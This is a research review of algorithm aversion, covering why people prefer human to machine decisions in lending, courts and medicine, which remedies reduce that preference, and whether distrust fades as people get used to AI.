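The preference for human advice was also weaker when a decision felt distant, for instance because it had little personal relevance. This may explain why participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues relied on algorithms even though they had to act on the advice, since guessing a stranger's weight for a small bonus had no bearing on their own lives.

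### What reduces refusal

The best-tested remedy is to let people change the algorithm's output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people at a university laboratory to predict how 20 high-school students had scored on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were more than twice as likely to choose the model as those who could not change them.

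A second experiment with 816 online participants varied how much they could adjust the algorithm's forecasts. A limit of 2 percentiles worked almost as well as a limit of 10. Participants with the 2-percentile limit moved the forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 online participants and a new task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals. The effect was about as large as in the earlier online experiment. They also tested whether it helps to show people how the model works.

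| Change | Chose the model without it | Chose the model with it |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust by up to 10 percentiles, laboratory (Dietvorst and colleagues) | 32% | 76% |
| Adjust by up to 10 percentiles, online (Dietvorst and colleagues) | 47% | 71% |
| Adjust by up to 2 percentiles, online (Dietvorst and colleagues) | 47% | 68% |
| Adjust by up to 50 bicycles (Bohlen and colleagues) | 51% | 74% |
| See how the model works (Bohlen and colleagues) | 60% | 64% |

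Small adjustments to a model's forecasts did little harm to accuracy in a third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. The 818 participants made ten forecasts, learned how well they had done, and chose a method for ten more. In the second round, those who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the model alone. Those who adjusted the forecasts freely missed by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgment missed by 24.5.

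Letting people adjust forecasts seems to reduce a general reluctance to commit to forecasts that aren't their own, rather than a particular distrust of machines. In a further experiment with 2,014 participants, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some people the model's forecasts and others those of a past participant. The chance to adjust the forecasts raised use of the model's from 46% to 69% and use of the person's from 21% to 41%.

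Loan officers who can adjust every score still have to open every file, so this remedy for algorithm aversion saves the lender time only if they later stop adjusting scores.

There is some evidence that letting people adjust a model may make them more willing to use it unaltered later. In the third experiment, 30% of people who had been able to adjust the model in the first round chose to use it unaltered in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unaltered from the start. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people forced to use the model had made no forecasts of their own and so had not seen how badly they would do.

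Transparency did much less in the experiment by Bohlen and colleagues. Their model added up the separate effects of six factors:

predicted rentals = baseline + effect of temperature + effect of time of day + …

Half the participants saw a chart of each effect. Among the 180 who had to choose whether to use the model, those who had seen the charts were 4 percentage points more likely to choose it. With so few people, the data fit anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 18. Participants saw the charts only once, before they knew they would have a choice. Charts like these are not a strong remedy, though a better and better-timed explanation might do more.

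Other remedies have modest effects on average. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23 (Hedges' g, which is similar to Cohen's d). Changing the setting where people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues single out two simple measures as promising: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and presenting the task as more objective.

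Qin and colleagues found a preference for humans of 0.50. An average remedy would remove a little under half of that preference, and a change of setting might remove all of it. This comparison is rough because the two meta-analyses pooled different tasks and measures.

### What better AI would change

Better AI should remove most refusal that comes from doubts about capability, at least in impersonal tasks. Qin and colleagues found that, for these tasks, people favoured humans by 0.47 where AI seemed less capable and favoured AI by 0.27 where it seemed more capable. If a fraud detector improves enough to move from the first group to the second, most people should come to accept it.

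People accept an improved algorithm more readily only if they believe it has improved. Castelo and colleagues found that evidence of superior performance is less convincing when a task seems subjective. But people may give an algorithm some credit for improvement before it happens. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 participants, who used algorithms more when a label described the algorithms as learning.

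In the meta-analysis, how capable the AI seemed made almost no difference for tasks that seem to need personal treatment. People favoured humans by 0.43 when AI seemed more capable and by 0.36 when it seemed less capable. The first figure comes from only 27 effect sizes, but Qin and colleagues found a similar result with 56 effect sizes when they split the ratings at the median.

This seems to conflict with the medical data, in which patients preferred an AI that they knew to be better. One likely reason for the difference is that those patients saw how the particular provider had performed, whereas the coders rated AI's ability at a task in general. A hospital may therefore persuade more patients by showing them its own system's record than by telling them that AI has become good at diagnosis.

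People's worry that an algorithm will overlook what is unique about them depends on its design as well as its accuracy. Patients who can describe their circumstances to a medical system and see its advice change in response have a reason to stop worrying, but loan applicants have no such reason when a model uses the same ten numbers for everyone, however accurate it becomes.

Accuracy does even less to reduce people's wish for control, since they also wanted to adjust forecasts that came from another person. It does not make a decision less personal for whoever it affects, or answer a moral objection to being judged by a machine.

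Better AI could increase one kind of resistance. Lu's explanation for the unemployment result is that people who fear being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it. If he is right, loan officers may be more resistant to a model that can do their whole job than to one that only helps with it.

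## Why might people want a human decision even when the machine is more accurate?

People may want a human decision because they doubt that the machine is as good as its record suggests, or because they care who decides as well as how often the decision is right. Better performance can remove the doubt once people believe the evidence. A preference for a human decision-maker would remain, although a large enough advantage may outweigh it.

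Suppose a lender convinces an applicant that its model makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers. If the applicant then accepts the model, they had objected to it because they doubted its competence. If they still want an officer, even at a higher risk of being wrongly refused, they prefer a human for reasons other than accuracy. Experiments rarely separate these motives cleanly, because researchers can tell participants that a machine is accurate but can't make them believe it.

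### Decisions about life and death

People very strongly prefer human decision-makers when lives are at stake. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked online participants in the United States and Canada about driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes. In the parole experiment, 240 people read that either a committee or a supercomputer would decide which prisoners to release, and rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The committee scored 3.42 and the computer 1.80, an effect size of 1.61.

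Those participants knew nothing about the computer's record, so they may have thought it would decide badly. Bigman and Gray therefore told participants in other experiments how the decision turned out. In one, an injured child needed an operation that could prevent paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. The operation succeeded, but participants still found it more acceptable for a doctor to have made the decision (3.43) than for a computer (2.71). This is better evidence that people prefer humans as such, though participants could still have thought the computer was a bad decision-maker that got lucky.

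When 201 people chose whether a doctor or a computer should decide about an operation, only 7% chose the computer if both had a 75% success rate. If the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer. Most people therefore seem to prefer a doctor, but not when the computer's success rate is 20 percentage points higher. The other 28% either valued a human decision more than the extra success or didn't believe the figures.

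When people saw only one decision-maker, a higher success rate did not significantly raise their rating of either a doctor or a computer. Each participant in that version learned that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, then rated either a doctor or a computer with a success rate of 75% or 95%. The doctor scored 2.94 and the computer 2.49. Participants may have been judging who has the standing to decide, which skill doesn't settle. A hospital that offers patients only the machine's decision may therefore meet more resistance than one that shows them the success rates of both the machine and the doctor.

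Bigman and Gray think people object to machine decisions partly because they see machines as lacking a full mind. Participants rated the parole computer 2.73 out of 5 for its capacity to think and plan and 1.20 for its capacity to feel, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the committee. If so, people should be more willing to accept a machine that seems to have feelings. The experimenters gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its own emotions. Its rating for feeling rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptance barely changed. This is a weak test, because participants still thought the expressive computer felt very little.

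Most people preferred a human to make the final decision. Of 100 people, 64 wanted a doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted a doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide alone.

All of these participants were judging a stranger's case. Bigman and Gray also chose the most serious decisions they could and did not test whether people object less when nobody's life is at risk, so their results are a poor guide to lower-stakes decisions such as car loans.

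### Keeping the final say

Some people who refuse a machine's decision may want control themselves, which a human decision-maker would not give them either. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) tested how people trade control against a better outcome. The abstract reports 841 participants, but the three experiments' samples add up to 631.

In each experiment, participants compared a human expert with an algorithm. Either one might let them approve its choice or act without asking, and either might offer a better or worse expected result. In the first experiment, people imagined investing part of their income for an expected return of 3% or 21%. In the second, they invested a real £1. In the third, they imagined using a dating service whose matches were 75% or 95% accurate.

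The table shows how much of the variation in people's preferences each factor explained, adding together the effects for the human and the algorithm.

| Experiment | Better outcome | Control over the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 46% | 3% |
| Real investment of £1 | 46% | under 1% |
| Imagined dating service | 18% | 28% |

In the investment experiments, people mostly chose the option expected to earn them more money and showed no significant preference for the human. In the dating experiment, people cared more about having the final say than about accuracy, and they were willing to use an algorithm to get it. On a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), preferences averaged 5.55 when only the algorithm gave them the final say and 2.22 when only the human did. When both offered the same control, the average was 3.1, a mild preference for the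 human.

These percentages depend on the options that Schaap and colleagues offered. The gap between a 3% and a 21% return is large, and few people mind losing control of £1. A smaller gain or a larger sum might have made control matter more.

The wish for control can slow automation where a machine acts on someone's behalf, because the software has to stop and wait for approval. It explains much less about why people want a human to make an institution's decisions about them. Loan applicants, for example, don't get the final say whether an officer or a model decides.

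### Human and AI judges

Courts are a better test of whether people want a human decision-maker for its own sake, because a defendant has no control over the verdict either way. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked Americans to rate the fairness of a legal procedure from 1 to 7. Each participant read about a man who was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, and both were described as highly competent.

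In the first experiment, with 1,710 participants, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. The gap was about as large for the camera as for manslaughter, which is surprising because Qin and colleagues found that people are more averse to AI where personal treatment seems necessary.

A second experiment, with 5,086 participants, covered only bail and found a gap of 0.58 points. That is an effect size of roughly 0.33, far smaller than the 1.61 that Bigman and Gray found for parole. Participants in the bail experiment judged whether a procedure was fair, while Bigman and Gray's participants judged whether the decision-maker should have the job at all. The bail participants had also read that the algorithm was very accurate, which may have removed some of their doubts.

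Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also varied whether John had a hearing and whether the decision was interpretable. In a hearing, he could speak to the judge or to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. If the decision was interpretable, anyone could trace how much each factor counted, but it did not come with reasons. Otherwise, it was too complex to describe simply.

A hearing raised the human judge's score by 0.36 points and the algorithm's by 0.23. Interpretability raised them by 0.34 and 0.26. These differences between the human's and the algorithm's gains could be due to chance, but neither change narrowed the gap when both judges followed the same procedure. The algorithm scored about as well as the human only when it held a hearing and made an interpretable decision and the human did neither. Such comparisons arise in practice because human judges decide many matters without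 a hearing, and an algorithm could offer one cheaply.

Much of the gap seems to come from doubt about competence. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia estimated how much of it different beliefs about the judge explained:

- how often the judge decides correctly: 29%
- whether the judge considered all the relevant facts: 27%
- whether the judge understood John's perspective: 12%
- whether John felt he could voice his arguments: 2%

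People's beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness together account for more than half of the gap, and these beliefs could change if machines performed better and more people knew it. The estimates are rough, though, because the experimenters measured these beliefs but did not vary them. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge might call it inaccurate for that reason.

Giving people reasons for a decision may do more for perceived fairness than making the system interpretable. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) presented 4,250 people in Germany with decisions about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Some participants saw only the outcome, some a statement that it followed the rules, and some the general criteria. Others also saw how the criteria applied to the case, or what would have changed the result. These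 individual explanations raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, and in some cases nearly closed the gap between the two.

A human reviewer can also close the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. When a human judge consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final authority, people rated the procedure as fair as an all-human one, even if the judge barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated decisions by AI alone as less fair but saw little difference between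 human judges with and without AI.

If a brief glance from a human is enough to satisfy applicants, their preference for a human could last indefinitely and hardly slow lending. For the lender with 1,000 applications a day, a 30-second glance at each file would take about eight hours of staff time, instead of 167 for ten-minute reviews. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that a nominal reviewer can make a bad algorithm look legitimate, which they call "human-washing". A nominal review would not count as meaningful human involvement, so a law that requires meaningful review can slow decisions more than public opinion does.

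### A hearing and someone to answer for the result

People who prefer a human judge may have good reasons that these ratings don't capture. One is that a person should be able to put their case to whoever decides it. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia trace this idea to two legal philosophers. Lon Fuller held that adjudication differs from other ways of deciding because the affected person takes part by presenting evidence and arguments. Jeremy Waldron argues that legal procedures show respect by treating people as having their own view of how the law applies to them.

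Part of the case for a hearing is practical. A loan applicant may know that a missed payment in the file was the bank's mistake. A simple scoring model can't take this into account, but a language model can read the applicant's explanation and revise its assessment.

The part about respect is harder to settle. On Fuller's view, a hearing before a machine is empty if the machine can't respond to reasons. Some philosophers would say that software only processes words without understanding them, however well it replies. But participants in the bail experiments thought a hearing before an algorithm made the procedure fairer, so many people apparently don't share this objection.

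A right to be heard requires a decision-maker that can change the result in response to what someone says, but it doesn't clearly require a human. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American legal guarantee of fair procedure. EU law already grants such a right for some automated decisions. As machines get better at answering objections, the wish to be heard should become a weaker reason to insist on a human.

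Accountability is another reason to want a human decision. A loan officer who refuses someone unfairly can apologise, lose a bonus or lose the job, but nobody can meaningfully punish a model. If no person made the decision, everyone at the lender may blame the software when the applicant complains.

The remedy is to make a person responsible for the decision, even if that person doesn't make it. Employers already answer for what their staff do. A lender could name an executive who must explain the model's refusals, pay compensation for wrongful ones and withdraw the model if it fails. One executive can answer for how the system makes 1,000 decisions a day, but can't claim to have weighed each case. Adding a nominal reviewer could make accountability worse, because they would take the blame for decisions they had no time to consider.

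People will probably keep wanting someone to answer for decisions, however accurate machines become. But a few staff can meet this demand, so it does little to slow automation.

### A judge who could stand in the dock

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make the argument that most clearly requires a human. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they accept that machines may come to outperform people, so they defend human judgment on grounds other than accuracy. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day be on trial for theft and, knowing this, decides as an equal. A machine can't go to prison, so it can't judge on these terms, however good its verdicts are.

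Under this argument, a judge has to imagine being in the defendant's place, so approving a machine's recommendation without thinking about it would not be enough. A right to contest the machine's decision would not be enough either unless the appeal went to a human, and even then a machine alone would have judged everyone who didn't appeal.

One objection is that the roles of judge and defendant are rarely reversible in practice. A wealthy judge is very unlikely to face the charges that most defendants face, and people already suspect judges of favouring their own class. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that what matters is that the same law binds both. But a judge who feels no real risk may feel little sympathy, so the benefit to defendants is uncertain.

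The argument is also limited in scope because it rests on equality between citizens. It is strongest for juries and criminal courts, and much weaker when a private company sets the terms of a car loan. Where it applies, better machines are no reason to abandon it. It would lose its force only if machines could themselves be defendants, or if people stopped caring whether their judges were their equals.

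### A right to a well-tested machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four possible justifications for a general right to a human decision and concludes that none is sufficient. Human decisions might be more accurate across the population. They might serve people's interests in taking part and receiving reasons. Machine decisions by the state might be too poorly reasoned or too little tailored to the individual. Finally, machine decisions might harm third parties. Huq argues that people should usually have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 10 in every 100 borrowers with a predicted 10% risk of default would default.

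Huq's case depends partly on how badly humans make decisions. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote his view that judges' discretion has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". Woods goes further in *Robophobia*, treating the preference for worse-performing humans as a bias that will do more harm as machines improve.

Even a right to appeal to a human can make decisions worse. An essay in Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades their children deserved and persuade a human to raise them. The same could happen in lending. Suppose 40 rejected applicants appeal, and the model was wrong about 10 of them. If the reviewers correct 8 of those errors but also approve 12 of the 30 applicants the model rightly refused, the appeals add 4 errors overall. If they wrongly approve only 4, the appeals remove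 4 errors. The essay recommends that reviews examine not only individual cases but also how well the whole system performs and how to improve it.

Evidence that a model is more accurate is a strong answer to people who want a human because they expect fewer mistakes, but a weaker one to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, whose objection is that the model is not the defendant's equal, however accurate it is. An applicant who was wrongly refused may also take little comfort in the model being right on average, and will still want someone to correct the mistake.

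The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq, suggests that the public may eventually demand that AI make government decisions. That seems most likely where later events reveal mistakes, as when a borrower defaults or a defendant on bail fails to appear. But no later event shows whether someone deserved ten years in prison rather than five, so a court would have no such record of mistakes to help persuade defendants that its model's sentences are fairer.

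## Does distrust fade as people get used to AI?

In experiments, people have become less averse to AI since about 2020, but it isn't clear that familiarity is the reason. People who use a system repeatedly learn how far to rely on it if they can see how often it is right. Without that feedback, their reliance seems to stay roughly where it began. People now judge AI to be about as competent as humans on average, but their feelings and behaviour towards it are still a little less favourable.

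### Three changes that look alike

Suppose that when loan officers disagreed with a lender's model, they deferred to it 50% of the time in 2024 and 70% of the time in 2026. The officers may have got used to the model, or the lender may have replaced it with a better one. Attitudes to AI may also have changed more generally, so that new officers in 2026 trusted a model more from their first day than new officers did in 2024.

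How long distrust slows automation depends on why it fades. If loan officers learn to trust a model only by using it, each new recruit has to build that trust anew, and customers who borrow once every few years have little chance to build it. A general shift in opinion would also affect people who have never used the model. If distrust fades because models improve, it could return when a new one performs worse than expected.

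Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show how to isolate the effect of repeated use. They compare two groups at the same moment. One has had the algorithm's help with every decision so far, and the other is getting it for the first time. They call the difference the habituation effect, and it fits into a simple sum:

full effect of assistance = effect on first use + habituation effect

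Suppose the lender gives the model to a random half of its officers in January and to the rest in June. On the first day of June, when officers disagree with the model, those who have had it since January defer to it on 70% of files, and those who have just received it defer on 62%. Habituation then accounts for the difference of 8 percentage points. Both groups have the same model in the same month, so neither a better model nor a change in public mood can explain the gap. Wang and Baiocchi focus on outcomes such as whether patients recover, but the same comparison can measure reliance. Their design also takes the algorithm away from some people, which shows whether using it has changed how well they work alone.

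There is little evidence on whether distrust fades as people get used to AI. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use.

Measuring a general shift in opinion requires a different study, in which researchers give the same task and the same description of an AI to new participants from the same population each year. To isolate the effect of improvements in the technology, they could randomly assign people with similar experience to an old or a new model in the same month, without telling them which they had.

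### The trend across two decades of studies

Two meta-analyses have looked for a change over time. Both compare different experiments from different years, so neither can cleanly separate the three causes.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to humans (d = −0.21), so a human would get the higher rating about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues describe this resistance as "rapidly evolving".

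*Descriptive Statistics*, the team's online analysis output, gives the averages by period. It separates people's judgments of the AI, such as how competent it seems, from their feelings about it and their behaviour. Negative numbers mean that people responded more favourably to humans than to AI.

| Year of publication | Effect sizes | All responses | Judgments | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
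| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010 to 2014 | 29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015 to 2019 | 97 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 to 2023 | 300 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Judgments of AI improved in every period and are now indistinguishable from judgments of humans. Feelings and behaviour also improved after 2019 but remain negative. The overall average barely moved before 2020 and then rose by 0.30, so distrust seems to have dropped suddenly rather than faded steadily. The figures before 2015 rest on few results, so the apparent worsening of feelings after 2010 may mean little.

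The same output gives a single time coefficient of 0.09, with a standard error of 0.03. This is probably the change for each standard deviation in the year of publication. It can hardly be the change per year, since that would add up to almost 2 over the two decades.

Something other than chatbots must account for much of the decline in resistance to AI. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, a summary from Valenzuela's business school, reports that resistance has fallen especially since 2022. But ChatGPT came out in November of that year and the newest studies in the data date from 2023, so researchers probably ran most of them before their participants had used it.

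Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants. They found a smaller average reluctance (d = −0.15) and estimated that d rises by 0.020 with each later year of publication. At that rate, the average would reach zero in seven or eight years. But the data are compatible with a rise of anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.038 a year, so it could take from four years to several decades. These projections also assume a steady rise, which may be wrong if most of the change came at once.

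The two teams searched much the same literature and probably included many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had used separate evidence.

### Could the studies have changed instead of the people?

A change in which decisions researchers study can produce a trend in measured aversion even if nobody changes their mind. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.45 for legal and public-safety decisions and −0.12 for operations and management. If early experiments had been split evenly between the two categories, the average would have been about −0.29. If only a tenth of later experiments had been in the legal and public-safety category, the average would have been about −0.15, and aversion would seem to have halved.

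The results also depend on which humans AI is compared with. People preferred human experts to AI by 0.27 but had no preference between AI and human non-experts. If more studies compared AI with non-experts, acceptance would therefore appear to grow even if attitudes stayed the same.

Li and colleagues guard better against this problem because they estimate the trend with a model that adjusts for 21 other features of the studies. These include whether the task raised moral or privacy concerns, whether the AI advised or acted, whether participants earned rewards for accuracy, and the age, sex and region of the sample. The trend remained after these adjustments, so changes in these features are unlikely to explain all of it. But most of the adjustments are crude. For example, the coders marked both hiring and court decisions "yes" for moral relevance, so the model would not adjust for a shift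 from studying one to studying the other.

Publication habits are harder to rule out. Li and colleagues found little sign of publication bias in several standard tests, but those tests are designed to detect weak results missing from the pool as a whole. They can't show whether editors preferred one kind of striking result in 2016 and the opposite kind in 2021. Algorithm aversion was the new finding after 2015 and algorithm appreciation after 2019, so a change in editors' tastes could have produced part of the jump. Such a change would not explain why studies from 2010 to 2014, before aversion had a name, found at least as much resistance.

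Most of these participants never used the AI, so improvements in the technology can't have affected them directly. About 90% of the effect sizes in *Descriptive Statistics* come from experiments that presented the AI only in text. When participants in 2022 responded more favorably than participants in 2016 to a sentence about an algorithm, the difference came from the wording or from what they already believed.

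Those beliefs may have become more accurate. Only 137 of the 440 effect sizes come from experiments that described the AI as at least as good as the human. In most of the others, participants had to guess how well the AI would do, and in 2012 a guess that a computer would do worse than a person was often right. Reluctance based on a correct guess isn't algorithm aversion, so its decline doesn't show that aversion has faded.

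### What people learn from repeated use

Experiments with repeated rounds come closer to showing the effect of familiarity. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the experimenters had told which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong.

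In the first experiment, 123 students each learned the correct answer after every conversation. The table shows how often they adopted the adviser's answer when it contradicted their own.

| Adviser's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% |

Students trusted the adviser a lot at first and lost that trust mainly when its advice turned out to be wrong. A good record helped, but trust had little room to rise.

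Another 128 students had the same conversations without learning the correct answers, and their reliance did not change systematically. For the fifth conversation, the experimenters chose a question on which the student had felt unsure. The adviser that had been right four times persuaded 90% of students, and the one that had been wrong four times persuaded 89%. Among students who had learned the correct answers, the figures were 95% and 61%.

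In a third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not. In a harder test at the end, the adviser argued against an answer that the student had confidently got right. Among students who got feedback, 67% gave in to an adviser with a perfect record and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Among those who got none, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

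These experiments are better evidence of how people learn than of whether a dislike of AI wears off. In the first two, the instructions mentioned only "an advisor", so the students may not have known that it was an AI. All five conversations also took place in one sitting. But a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues did compare AI with human advisers. Participants followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%, and a good record helped the AI more than it helped the humans.

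*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) describes an earlier feedback experiment with a similar result. Participants who learned the outcomes came to trust an accurate system more over time, although their trust fell in the next task whenever they had followed the AI and it had done worse than they would have done alone.

Loan officers rarely learn quickly whether a model's score was right. If the results carry over to them, an officer who distrusts the model at the start could still distrust it after reading thousands of files, and one who trusts it too much may not find out. A lender that wanted officers to learn would have to show them how accurate the model's past scores were.

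### Recovering from errors

How quickly trust recovers seems to depend on how bad the errors were. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, ran a betting game with 60 rounds. In each round, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment before learning the truth. For one group, the AI's confidence matched its accuracy throughout. For another, the AI gave five confidently wrong answers in a row after the tenth round and then went back to normal.

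The five errors had a lasting effect on bets, which averaged 5 cents among people who had seen them and 7 cents among people who had not. When Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of errors, people who had seen five were still betting 5.3 cents after round 40, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen none. The drop after a single confident error was small enough to be due to chance.

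Isolated mistakes did less harm to trust in an experiment that Kahr describes, in which 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after an error but soon recovered. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), ratings of a robot that helps people bathe fell after its first mistakes, then returned almost to their original level although the mistakes continued. The researchers could not explain the rebound, but suggested that people may not have found those mistakes very serious.

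Early errors generally reduce reliance on an algorithm more than late ones. *When Algorithms Err* reports two experiments in which a large error at the start reduced reliance substantially and persistently, whereas an error after long use had a smaller, temporary effect. In the experiment on legal cases, though, reliance fell after an early error but not significantly after a late one, and it recovered in both cases. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, Chacón Hiriart, Kausel and Reyes Torres followed people over several days and found that participants penalised inaccurate algorithms more than equally inaccurate humans. Most of the penalty arose early, and participants' use of advice then tended to stabilise.

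A lender that launches a weak model and improves it later may therefore face more distrust than one that waits for the better model. Giving people more control over how to use the predictions may reduce this problem. In *When Algorithms Err*, the timing of an error no longer mattered much when people had more control.

People may not respond in proportion even when they can see that a tool is better. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents among those who saw one failure, 24 cents among those who saw three and 21 cents among those who saw five.

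If the tool had worked as often for participants as in the demonstration, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the record they saw. Bids rose by only 6 cents between the worst and best records, rather than 20. Some of the gap may reflect caution, the effort of writing a prompt, or participants' doubts about their own prompts. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, although they might look especially foolish.

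### When everyone else uses it

People can also become more willing to use AI because their colleagues do, with no change in the technology or in their own experience. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked 245 people in the United Kingdom to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm. The employee needed help with a market analysis and consulted either an AI tool or a senior analyst. The firm's usual practice was either to ask the AI or to ask the analyst. The client then complained about the result, and participants rated their regret from 1 to 5.

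When colleagues or managers usually asked the analyst, choosing the AI raised regret by 1.14 points. When they usually asked the AI, choosing the AI raised it by about 0.62 points, so a norm of using AI removed nearly half of the extra regret. Whether the employee had observed a manager or colleagues made no significant difference.

Blame may explain some of the distrust that remains. An officer who follows a colleague's bad advice can blame the colleague. Participants blamed AI less than they would have blamed a human, so an employee who relied on it bore more of the responsibility.

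If this carries over to real workplaces, distrust could delay adoption at first and then weaken quickly, because each person who starts using AI makes it safer for the next. Kornowicz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which seeing others use an algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. Their own evidence is less direct, because they measured imagined regret after a failure and participants did not choose whether to use AI.

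### Using AI and worrying about it

What people say about AI can differ from what they do with it. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, the students followed the adviser that was always wrong as often on the final question as the one that was always right, even though they recognised afterwards that it had made more mistakes. Li and colleagues found the opposite gap across experiments. After their adjustments, acceptance was 0.27 lower when researchers measured behaviour than when they measured attitudes. A survey could therefore overstate or understate how much distrust will slow a system down.

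In US surveys, both the use of AI and worry about it have risen. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 50% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Pew also found that the share who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 34%.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because in most experiments researchers ask whether an AI or a human should do a particular task, whereas Pew asked about AI in daily life generally. Someone can find a chatbot useful for writing letters and still worry about its effect on jobs. Using it may even increase the worry, if people see how much of their own work it can do.

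People also mostly use AI for advice, and they object more when it acts on its own. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Li and colleagues found that people accepted AI less when it carried out a task than when it gave advice, with an adjusted difference of 0.34. Someone who uses a chatbot to compare car loans may therefore be just as unhappy as before when a model rejects her loan application.

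Because of that difference, average resistance could rise if companies replace AI that advises with AI that acts, even if nobody becomes more hostile to either kind.

### Where distrust persists

Resistance is strongest where the decision is most serious. Besides legal decisions, *Descriptive Statistics* gives averages of −0.40 for social welfare and −0.80 for transport, though the transport figure rests on only seven effect sizes. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.20 lower when a task involved moral judgment and 0.23 lower when it involved sensitive personal data. A loan application involves sensitive data, and many applicants would say it also involves moral judgment. These averages pool all the years, so they don't show whether resistance is fading more slowly in these areas.

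Findings on how acceptance of AI differs between countries are inconsistent. Li and colleagues found somewhat higher acceptance in English-speaking countries, while Zehnle and colleagues found no clear difference between America, Europe and Asia. Esade cites earlier work by Valenzuela that found Western societies more sceptical than Eastern ones. A meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for humans in countries with more internet use, which is another reason to doubt that exposure alone produces acceptance.

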